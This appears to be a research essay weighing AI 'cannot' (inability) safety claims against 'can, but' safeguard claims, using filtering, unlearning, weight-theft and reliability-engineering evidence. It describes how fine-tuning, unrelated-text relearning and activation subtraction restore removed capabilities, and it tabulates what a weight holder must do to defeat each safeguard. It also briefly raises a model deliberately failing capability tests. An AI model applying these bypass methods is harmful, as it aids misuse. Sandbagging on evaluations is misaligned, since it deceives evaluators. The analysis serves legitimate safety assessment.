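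Then they fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had removed. Even the largest, with three billion parameters, recovered its lost performance after 12 to 20 hours on one chip, costing $47 to $79. Fine-tuning slightly reduced the models' ability on other proteins. Filtering held up much less well here than in O'Brien and colleagues' study, most likely because anyone can download viral sequences. The protection a filter gives depends heavily on how hard the removed information is to find.

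Other researchers have tried to remove a capability more thoroughly. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as bad at medical text as a model trained on unfiltered text with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. One of the filtered models wrote that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria".

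Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained against the subject itself. They removed the most medical fifth of the text, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about one billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 100,000 tokens, while one also trained against medicine needed 2.1 million. The ratio between the two grew with model size, from 3 at 113 million parameters to 20 at a billion.

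Twenty short novels is still little text for an attacker to train on, about 0.01% of what the model originally trained on. The figure is far below O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million tokens partly because the two experiments used different measures. Predicting medical prose as well as before is probably easier than answering specific questions correctly, and the model trained against medicine was still behind the filtered one on medical questions when the attack ended. An attacker cares about the answers, so O'Brien and colleagues' measure is closer to what matters, but neither experiment used a model anywhere near the size of today's leading ones.

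### Why unlearning is weaker

A developer who discovers a dangerous skill after training can try unlearning, which is much cheaper than retraining from scratch. Results from 2026 give little reason to call unlearning elimination.

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with a leading unlearning method. For their largest models, an attacker needed only about one-thirteenth as many tokens to undo the unlearning as to undo the filtering of medical words, even though the unlearned model had initially appeared to have less medical knowledge. They conclude that removing a capability from a base model that already has it is extremely hard.

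In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a model so that it no longer gave out a planted secret, then trained it on the secret again. The secret came back after one to three training steps, depending on which part of the model they had edited. An unedited model took two steps. The edit had therefore changed what the model wrote without making the secret much harder to restore.

Sometimes an attacker can restore a capability without the missing information. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method meant to make a model forget everything outside a few permitted subjects. After the model was fine-tuned on 400 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, attacks on it succeeded about 40% of the time. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) and *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) also found that training on unrelated material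 can revive what a model had supposedly forgotten. The second paper traced much of the recovery to the weights moving back towards their values before the unlearning, which had often changed them only slightly. But the planted secret stayed hidden when the researchers trained the edited model on background text that didn't contain it.

An attacker can also recover some of the knowledge without any training. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after unlearning, found the direction in which unlearning had shifted it, and subtracted that shift while the model was running. Some of the lost knowledge returned, and this held for several unlearning methods. The method as described needs the model from before unlearning, which an outsider may not have, so it is stronger evidence that the knowledge remains than that an attacker could recover it.

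A plant manager would see this capability as solvent sealed in a drum rather than removed from the site. The seal may be enough against people who aren't looking for the solvent, but a deliberate opponent will be looking for it.

### When the weights get out

Most safeguards on a commercial AI model, such as classifiers, account checks and monitoring, are outside the weights, so a stolen copy runs without them. Trained refusals are in the weights, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo them at negligible cost.

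| Measure | What someone with the weights must do to defeat it |
|---|---|
| Classifiers, monitoring and account checks | Nothing, as they do not come with the weights |
| Refusal training | Run up to a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or use a jailbreak |
| Unlearning | Run between one and a few hundred steps, sometimes on unrelated text |
| Filtered training data | Get the missing information, then fine-tune for up to thousands of steps or put it in the prompt |
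| Too little general ability | Train a much better model |

Theft of a model's weights is the strongest reason to rank "cannot" above "can, but". The safeguards then fail together, from one cause, as the protective layers at Bhopal did. An absent capability does not depend on who holds the weights, so a model that really is too weak to help with a biological weapon is still too weak after it is stolen.

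This matters even for a company that never publishes its weights. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that somebody gets serious help past a developer's safeguards while the model is in service, and a 2% chance that somebody steals the weights in that time. The total chance of failure is about 2.1%, and making the safeguards ten times better reduces it only to about 2.0%. To do better, the developer has to protect the weights more securely or leave out the capability. As in the comparison of the two chemical plants, the better the safeguards are on paper, the larger the share of the total risk that comes from the chance that they are not in place at all.

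The case for ranking a missing capability above a safeguard is even stronger when attackers are involved, because they can rephrase a request many times, share what works, bribe an employee or break into a server. They may eventually find a gap in a safeguard this way, but if the capability is missing, they have to add it by obtaining data, tools or a better model.

A company that publishes its weights cannot support a safeguard claim that depends on its own servers. It cannot rely on a propensity claim either, because users can retrain the model to behave differently. It can claim only that the model lacks the capability, or that the model adds little to what people can already get elsewhere.

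The table also shows the limits of this argument. Once the weights are out, an inability produced by filtering is much harder to remove than a classifier, but reversing it may cost an attacker less than $100 if the data is available. Only the bottom row describes a nearly permanent absence, and the newest models are nowhere near it. Attackers also need some machine learning skill, which Maiwald and colleagues say some would-be attackers lack. That barrier will probably shrink as AI agents get better at programming, since fine-tuning a model is a programming task.

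A false inability claim is also harder to correct. A developer that learns of a jailbreak that defeats its classifier can repair the classifier the same day or suspend the model, but nobody can recall the copies of a published model that turns out to have a capability its developer said it lacked. An inability claim about a published model therefore has to be right the first time, which is difficult because it is hard to prove that a capability is absent.

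For a closed model with well-protected weights, the advantage of inability shrinks as theft becomes less likely. If the chance of theft is one in a million instead of 2%, the safeguards' failure rate dominates again, and a developer may reasonably prefer good safeguards it can measure to an inability it can't establish. O'Brien and colleagues describe a way to use both. A company could train its model on filtered data and keep the sensitive information in a separate database that only trusted customers can connect to the model. A thief who took only the weights would get the filtered model, while trusted customers could still do their work.

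### How soon a successor gains the skill

An inability claim can also stop being true when the developer releases a better model. The evaluator METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

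At that rate horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If the harmful task is m times as long as the tasks a model can now manage, later models should catch up after roughly:

months = 3.6 × log₂(m)

Suppose some harmful software project would take a skilled person a month of full-time work, about 160 hours. That is roughly six times the current horizon, so on this trend, in about nine months a public model would be able to complete the project with a 50% success rate. A hundredfold margin would last two years. Even very large margins therefore add little time, because each doubling of the margin adds only 3.6 months.

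The trend seems fairly solid for the tasks METR measures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would change the nine months to somewhere between eight and ten. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low, which would shift the date by about four months. Harder tasks may also have gone to stronger human testers, and ErnestScribbler could not check whether this distorted the doubling time.

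It is much less clear that harmful projects resemble METR's tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Judgement was also one of the main things Mythos 5.2 still lacked in Anthropic's biology exercise, so the software trend may overstate how quickly models will be able to design new weapons.

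Naam (2026) makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares estimates of METR-style horizons with internal OpenAI and Google figures for the tasks their staff give to models. The estimated length of task that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, real work would lag the trend by about 18 months. Naam says the gap is growing, which would make the lag longer.

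Nine months is therefore best read as a low estimate of how long the claim in the example would last. Even if actual progress is half as fast, the claim would last only about a year and a half. An engineer who removes a solvent from a chemical plant can expect the benefit to last for decades if the plant reviews its changes properly.

A model released today still will not gain the skill by itself. Its weights do not change, and new tools and software can extend its abilities only to a limited degree. But eventually the developer can no longer make the same claim about its newest model, which customers usually move to. Safeguards carry over better. A company can put the same classifiers and account checks in front of a successor, though it has to test them again because a stronger model may help attackers in new ways.

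Filtering training data might let a developer keep an inability claim for longer than the trend suggests, because it can filter the data for every new model. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. But the largest language model in these filtering experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and a much more capable model might infer some of what the filter removed. It would also be better at using any documents an attacker supplied.

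### When another model can do it

Even if one model permanently lacks a dangerous capability, an attacker can use another model that has it. Unlike the smaller chlorine tank, a model without the capability creates no new hazard elsewhere, but the people who would have misused it may still cause the harm.

Suppose 1,000 people want help with a cyber attack, and a developer's new model lacks the skill. If 900 of them can get the same help from a model with published weights, the developer has prevented harm from at most 100. The same limit applies if the developer's model has the skill but a perfect filter turns all 1,000 away. Switching reduces the value of both measures and gives no reason to rank one above the other.

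O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models tended to lag six to twelve months behind closed ones, and Maiwald and colleagues wrote in 2026 that open models might make frontier capabilities more accessible within a few months. A leading developer that keeps a capability from the public may therefore delay its spread by only a few months to a year. The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it, for instance to repair software before attackers have the same tools.

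Developers could delay the spread for longer by acting together, but a single developer that releases a model with the dangerous skill can undo the effort. If ten developers are each 90% likely to keep the skill out of the models they publish, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is only about 35%. In practice they watch each other, and Moonshot's defence of K3.1 Pro suggests that a company has less reason to hold back a capable model once a rival has published one.

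## What makes one safety claim stronger than another

As long as a model lacks a dangerous capability, people are better protected than they would be by safeguards around a model that has it. Premise 5 adds the seemingly obvious point that a claim of better protection is a stronger claim.

Suppose, though, that a tenant who worries about gas leaks is choosing between two flats. One landlord says from memory that the flat has no gas supply, but the kitchen has a capped pipe that may still be connected. The other says that the flat has a gas boiler and an alarm, and produces an engineer's certificate from last week. If the first flat really has no gas, no alarm could make the second as safe, but the first landlord has weaker evidence.

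### Protection and confidence

One safety claim can be stronger than another because it describes more protection, if true, or because there is better reason to believe it. "No gas supply" describes more protection than "a working alarm", but the tenant has better reason to believe the claim about the alarm, because it is backed by a certificate, while the claim about the gas supply rests on a landlord's memory.

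The hierarchy of controls ranks controls by how much protection they give. It doesn't rank how confident we can be that a control is in place, because a manager choosing between a winch and a harness seldom doubts which one the company has bought. Premise 5 is therefore true if "stronger" means more protective, but does not follow if it means more certain. A regulator reading a safety case needs to assess both protection and confidence.

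One formula combines them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were writing about catastrophes that scientists consider very unlikely, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the scientists' argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The total risk is the risk if the safety argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The reader's estimate should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

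If the report had called the catastrophe impossible rather than extremely unlikely, the reader's estimate would have been 1 in a million instead of about 1.001 in a million. The difference is small because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

An inability claim is the claim that a model cannot contribute to a particular harm. If it is true, the model adds no risk of that harm, so the remaining risk depends on how likely the claim is to be false and what happens if it is. The chance of error is seldom tiny, even in careful work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received the scrutiny given to those in top journals. Retraction catches only the flaws that somebody notices, so the true share of seriously flawed papers is probably higher.

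### A calculation with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody knows the real figures for any current model. A developer claims that one model lacks a dangerous capability. The claim has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is false, every attempt to misuse the model succeeds. A second model has the capability, but a safeguard has a 98% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others.

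Here q is the chance that the inability claim is false, p is the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguard, and n is the number of attempts.

| Protection | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Inability claim alone | q | q × n |
| Safeguard alone | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | p × n |
| Both on one model | q × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] | q × p × n |

With q at 10% and p at 2%, the results are:

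| Protection | Chance of success in one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 | Average successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability claim alone | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Safeguard alone | 2% | 87% | 2 |
| Both on one model | 0.2% | 9% | 0.2 |

For a single attempt, the safeguard is five times safer. For 100 attempts, the safeguard will very probably fail at least once, while the chance that the inability claim fails is still 10%, because either the model has the capability or it does not, and repeating the attempt changes nothing. The two chances cross at:

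n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

Here that is a little over five attempts. The chance that somebody has beaten the safeguard is 9.6% after five attempts and 11.4% after six.

Comparing the average number of successes gives the opposite ranking, however many attempts people make. If the inability claim has a 10% chance of being false, and all 100 attempts succeed when it is false, the average is 10 successes.

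The choice between these measures depends on the harm. If one success could start a pandemic, the chance of any success matters most, and the inability claim is stronger over many attempts. If the harm is a break-in at a small business, 100 break-ins are about 100 times as bad as one, so the average matters more and the safeguard claim is stronger. A company that ranks "cannot" above "can, but" without naming the harm or the number of attempts omits most of what determines the ranking.

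Small changes to the inputs also move the crossover a long way. If the inability claim had a 1% chance of being false instead of 10%, it would carry the lower risk from the first attempt, on both measures. If the safeguard let through one attempt in 10,000, the safeguard would carry the lower risk for about the first 1,050 attempts.

### The same problem in software

Software engineers had to make a similar comparison in the 1990s. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes two ways of arguing that safety-critical software is safe. "Perfectionists" try to show that a program contains no dangerous fault, while "statistical" assessors test it under realistic conditions and estimate how often it fails. Because they collect different evidence and state different conclusions, it is usually hard to tell whose argument is stronger.

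Bertolino and Strigini put both into one formula. If P is the probability that the program has no dangerous fault and p is the chance that a faulty one fails each time somebody uses it, the chance of getting through n uses without a failure is:

P + (1 − P) × (1 − p)ⁿ

If P is the probability that software contains no dangerous fault, the chance of any failure in n flights is at most 1 − P, however large n becomes. An airliner model with 400 aircraft, each making 300 flights a year for 30 years, makes 3.6 million flights. Software that fails once in ten million flights has a 30% chance of failing at least once in that time. An assessor who is 90% sure that the software contains no dangerous fault can put the chance at 10% or less.

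A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system may have to act only 60 times in 30 years. If it fails on average once in every thousand uses, the chance of any failure in that time is about 6%, so nobody needs to claim that it is perfect.

A popular AI model is more like the airliner, at least if many people try to misuse it, which is a good reason to value a believable inability claim more highly as a model's audience grows. But Bertolino and Strigini add that even moderate trust in perfection is very hard to earn, except perhaps for extremely simple programs. Language models are far from simple, and the nearest equivalent of a simple program is a model as weak as GPT-2.

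They also suggest estimating P by counting how many similar programs from the same company turned out to be free of faults. In 1998 nobody was collecting those figures. If someone recorded every published inability finding for AI and whether later testers overturned it, a regulator could replace the invented 10% with an estimate based on that record.

### How wrong a false claim would be

We can know that a program has a 99% chance of being perfect without knowing how it would behave if it had a fault. The first Ariane 5 rocket, for example, flew with a fault in its guidance software that was certain to destroy it. Bertolino and Strigini therefore recommend realistic testing even to developers who aim for perfect programs, because a single test can rule out a fault that bad.

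The invented inability claim was an Ariane case, since every attempt succeeded if the claim was false. Capability tests can justify a less severe assumption. If the model has failed 60 out of 60 realistic tasks, its true success rate is probably no more than 5%. At 5%, the risk from one attempt falls from 10% to 0.5%, and the average number of successes in 100 attempts falls from 10 to 0.5. Both figures are lower than the safeguard's.

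Capability tests make the claim more likely to be true and limit the damage if it is false. They limit the damage only if attackers are no better than the testers at getting results from the model. If the model deliberately failed them, the tests would do neither.

The safeguard's 2% deserves the same suspicion, since it is also only a claim. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, give a simple worst case. If an assessor believes that a system's failure rate is below y, with a chance x of being wrong, the probability of failure next time can be as high as:

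x + y − xy

If there is a 5% chance that the 2% figure is badly wrong, the risk for one attempt could be 6.9%, more than three times the stated rate. The inability claim, with its original 10%, would then be stronger from the third attempt onwards instead of the sixth.

Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 experts to judge a real safety system. Three expected a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that the system would fail less than once in 100 demands, yet their beliefs implied an average failure rate of about one in 100. The average was that high because they left a small chance that the true rate was much higher.

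### Attacks that people can reuse

The calculation also assumed that attempts are independent, which is its least realistic assumption for AI. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it or post it for others.

Suppose the first successful attack is reusable, so that every later attempt succeeds too. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is still 87%, but the average number of successes rises from 2 to about 57:

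n − [(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)ⁿ]

The inability claim, at 10, now has the better average as well. The safeguard had looked five times better than the inability claim but is now nearly six times worse, even though the testers' figure of 2% was correct.

Dependence between attempts can also help a safeguard. If 100 attackers all copy the same untested method from a forum, and that method has a 2% chance of working, they will all succeed or all fail. The chance of any success is only 2%, though the average number of successes is still 2.

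The developer can limit the damage by finding and blocking each attack. Attackers will discover at most two working attacks on average in 100 attempts, so if the developer blocks each one after five uses, the average number of uses cannot exceed 10. The failure rate that red teams measure before release is therefore only part of the evidence for a safeguard claim. How quickly the developer notices and fixes a failure may matter as much, and a fixed test set cannot measure that.

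### Claiming both

A developer who uses several layers of protection, as defence in depth recommends, does not have to choose between the claims. In the bottom row of the results, combining the two measures cuts the single-attempt risk to 0.2%, a tenth of the risk with the safeguard alone.

Engineers are normally wary of multiplying probabilities like this. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) cites experiments in which different versions of a program did not fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another. Two AI classifiers have the same problem. If each misses 2% of attacks, the share both miss is probably well above 0.04%, because a cleverly disguised request is hard for both.

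Littlewood and Rushby show that the multiplication is safe in one special case, when one part is merely reliable and the other may be perfect. Their work was inspired by Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two shutdown systems. The main system ran on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly call it faultless, and it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults at all. Whether the backup is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next, so the main system's failure on a difficult demand has no bearing on it.

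An inability claim and a safeguard fit this pattern, although Littlewood and Rushby were not writing about AI. If an attack gets past a filter, the request was well disguised, but the model is no more likely to have the skill needed to carry it out. A second safeguard of the same kind may therefore add less protection than its test results suggest, while a credible inability claim adds nearly all the protection it would provide alone.

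The exception is a cause that defeats both at once. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for it, C:

probability of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × q × p

British nuclear assessors generally won't accept a value of C, the chance that a shared cause defeats both safeguards, below about one in 100,000, however good the evidence. For an AI developer, the obvious shared cause is a gap in its list of threats. If the same people decide which attacks to test the model on and which requests to train the classifiers on, both will miss any route to harm that those people overlook. If there is a 1% chance of that, the risk for one attempt rises from 0.2% to about 1.2%, and most of it comes from the list. Hiring a separate team to draw up a second list might then reduce the risk more than improving the classifiers or the tests.

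Weight theft removes only the safeguards, so the risk rises to 10% per attempt and stays there.

The ranking still matters when a developer claims both inability and a safeguard, because the developer has to decide which layer to spend money on. According to Raheemy and colleagues, the International Council on Mining and Metals calls a control critical if losing it would greatly increase the risk even with all the others working. With the invented numbers, the critical layer depends on how the developer measures risk. Losing the safeguard raises the average number of successes in 100 attempts from 0.2 to 10 but barely changes the chance of at least one. Losing the inability raises that chance from 9% to 87%.

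The nuclear industry has mostly treated removing hazards and adding layers of protection as complementary. The IAEA's 2009 report on small reactors presents inherent and passive features as ways to achieve defence in depth, and adds that smaller reactors still need adequate defence in depth if their owners want to put them close to users.

### Ranking by evidence instead

Another approach is to let evidence decide a measure's rank. The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, a British professional body, divides controls into barriers and safeguards. A barrier is a control that assessors have judged robust and reliable enough to be a main protection. A safeguard supports the barriers but is too weak to be one, like a warning sign or a training course. (This is a narrower use of "safeguard" than in AI, where a filter good enough to be the main protection would still have that name.)

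On this scheme, a measure's rank depends on the evidence that it works. A flare with a section of pipe missing, like the one at Bhopal, would not have counted as a barrier, whatever its design. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability, if based on a dozen hurried tests, would rank below a classifier that outsiders had attacked for months.

Raheemy and colleagues object that the institute never sets a threshold for "sufficiently robust". The same measure might be a barrier at one company and a safeguard at another, depending on how much each spends on upkeep. This variation makes it hard for a regulator to decide consistently, but it seems realistic, since a classifier that a company retrains every week gives different protection from the same classifier after two years of neglect.

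Hallowell's direct-control test instead checks whether a measure keeps working when somebody makes an unrelated mistake. Its strongest type, the "absolute" direct control, includes both switching off the power and fitting a machine guard. Removing a hazard and guarding against it can therefore get the same top grade.

An absent capability easily passes Hallowell's test, since no slip by a user or an employee can supply it. A classifier that runs on every request probably passes too. Account checks do worse, because the reviewer can make the mistake, for example by believing a forged university letter. But the test covers only unintentional errors, and AI developers face people who deliberately try to defeat protections, so a version for AI would have to measure whether a protection survives such attempts. Classifiers and trained refusals would then do much worse, while an absent capability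 would do well until someone retrained the model.

Dependability engineers, who study how far people can justifiably rely on computer systems, give confidence the most weight. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) examines a safety argument's logic, its probabilities, the objections critics can raise and the risks that remain. None of these checks depends on where a measure sits in a hierarchy. British nuclear operators must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and a study group recommended that they also be as confident as is reasonably practicable. Nobody had adopted this recommendation by 2007, when Bloomfield and colleagues described it.

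Applied to AI, this approach could even reverse the order and rank external safeguards above inability. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) starts from the premise that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence. Engineers also have to understand how a system works inside, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI at present. They would therefore trust the AI itself as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems, some of them conventionally engineered. An inability claim is entirely about the AI, whose inner workings nobody understands, whereas an engineer can read every line of a rule in ordinary code that stops a model from reaching the internet.

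The reversal is only partial, though. The classifiers that AI companies rely on most are themselves AI models, nearly as opaque as the models they guard, so they would deserve little more trust. And a wide enough safety margin can justify confidence in an inability claim even if nobody understands how the model works.

### The case for a default order

Defenders of the hierarchy reasonably argue that it is still useful even if evidence should decide between finished claims, because somebody has to choose the measures before there is any evidence about them.

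Adding a filter to a finished model is quick and does not disrupt the people who trained it. To leave material out of the training data, developers must decide months earlier and may have to give up something customers want. Without a default, a busy team will usually add the filter and may never ask whether the model needed the skill it blocks. Feakins and colleagues describe eliminating hazards as the first line of defence in risk management, followed by reducing the risk from those that remain and documenting whatever risk is left. An order like that makes developers consider removal while it is still easy, and give a reason if they reject it.

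Ranking purely by evidence would also tend to favor safeguards, even where they protect people less, because their failures are easier to measure.

The argument against applying a default to claims is that it rewards the wrong kind of effort. Under policies like Google's, an inability finding exempts the developer from a list of further requirements. If such a finding also counts as the strongest claim available, the developer has two reasons to make it and little reason to test hard enough to disprove it. Even an honest team could end up making the claim because it stopped testing a little early.

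It seems sensible to apply the hierarchy to designs and not to claims. A developer planning its next model should first have to ask whether the model can do without a dangerous skill. Once the model exists, a regulator should judge the developer's claims about it on the evidence, with no extra credit for claims that the model cannot do something. Britain's nuclear regulator already works roughly this way, except that it gives claims about passive systems some initial credit. For AI, it may be reasonable to give inability claims some initial credit, though less, where theft of the weights is a serious possibility.

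### Two claims reworded

Much of the difficulty in comparing safety claims comes from vague wording. "Our model cannot help anyone attack critical infrastructure" and "our safeguards prevent attacks on critical infrastructure" are both too vague to compare. The nuclear consultants of 1991 accepted "inherently safe" only when the hazard was named, and wanted "walkaway safe" replaced by a number of hours. Claims about AI could likewise name the hazard, the conditions, the duration and the evidence.

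Buhl and colleagues want a safety case to specify the system, the changes it allows for, its assumptions and how long it is valid. Their sketch of an inability case includes a margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for further training with more than a tenth of the original computing power. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer must write a new safety case. They also want developers to explain how confident they are in each claim.

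An inability claim on this pattern might read as follows, with every figure invented:

> The hazard is that a person without technical training uses this model to break into a water company's control systems. The model lacks the skill to give that person effective help. This claim applies to the version we released on 1 March, with its refusals removed, with any tools available on that date, and after further training with up to a tenth of the original computing power. It lapses after six months, or as soon as anyone gets the model to complete one of our test tasks. Our evidence is that the model failed all 300 practice break-ins, most of which were much easier than the real task. We put the chance that the claim is false at 5%.

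And a safeguard claim about the same hazard, for a more capable model:

> The hazard is that a person without technical training uses this model to break into a water company's control systems. Our classifiers and account checks stop at least 999 in 1,000 attempts to get effective help with this. The claim covers people who use the model through our servers, not anyone with a copy of the weights. It lapses after three months, or as soon as anyone reports an attack that works repeatedly. If an attack is reported, we will block it or suspend the model within a day. Our evidence is that outside testers made 3,000 varied attempts and none succeeded. We think there is a 2% chance that the 999 in 1,000 figure is badly wrong.

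Both are clumsier than the originals, but they give a reader something to check. An outsider could ask to see the 300 break-ins, or object that 3,000 attempts by professionals reveal little about a method nobody has thought of yet. The six-month limit also stops a company from relying on an old finding after new tools have made the model more useful to attackers.

If every attempt succeeds when a claim is false, and attempts are otherwise independent, the safeguard claim implies a lower chance of any success than the inability claim for about the first 30 attempts, and a higher chance after that. If someone steals the weights, the safeguard claim no longer applies, but the inability claim still applies for the rest of its six months, provided the thief does no more training than it allows for.
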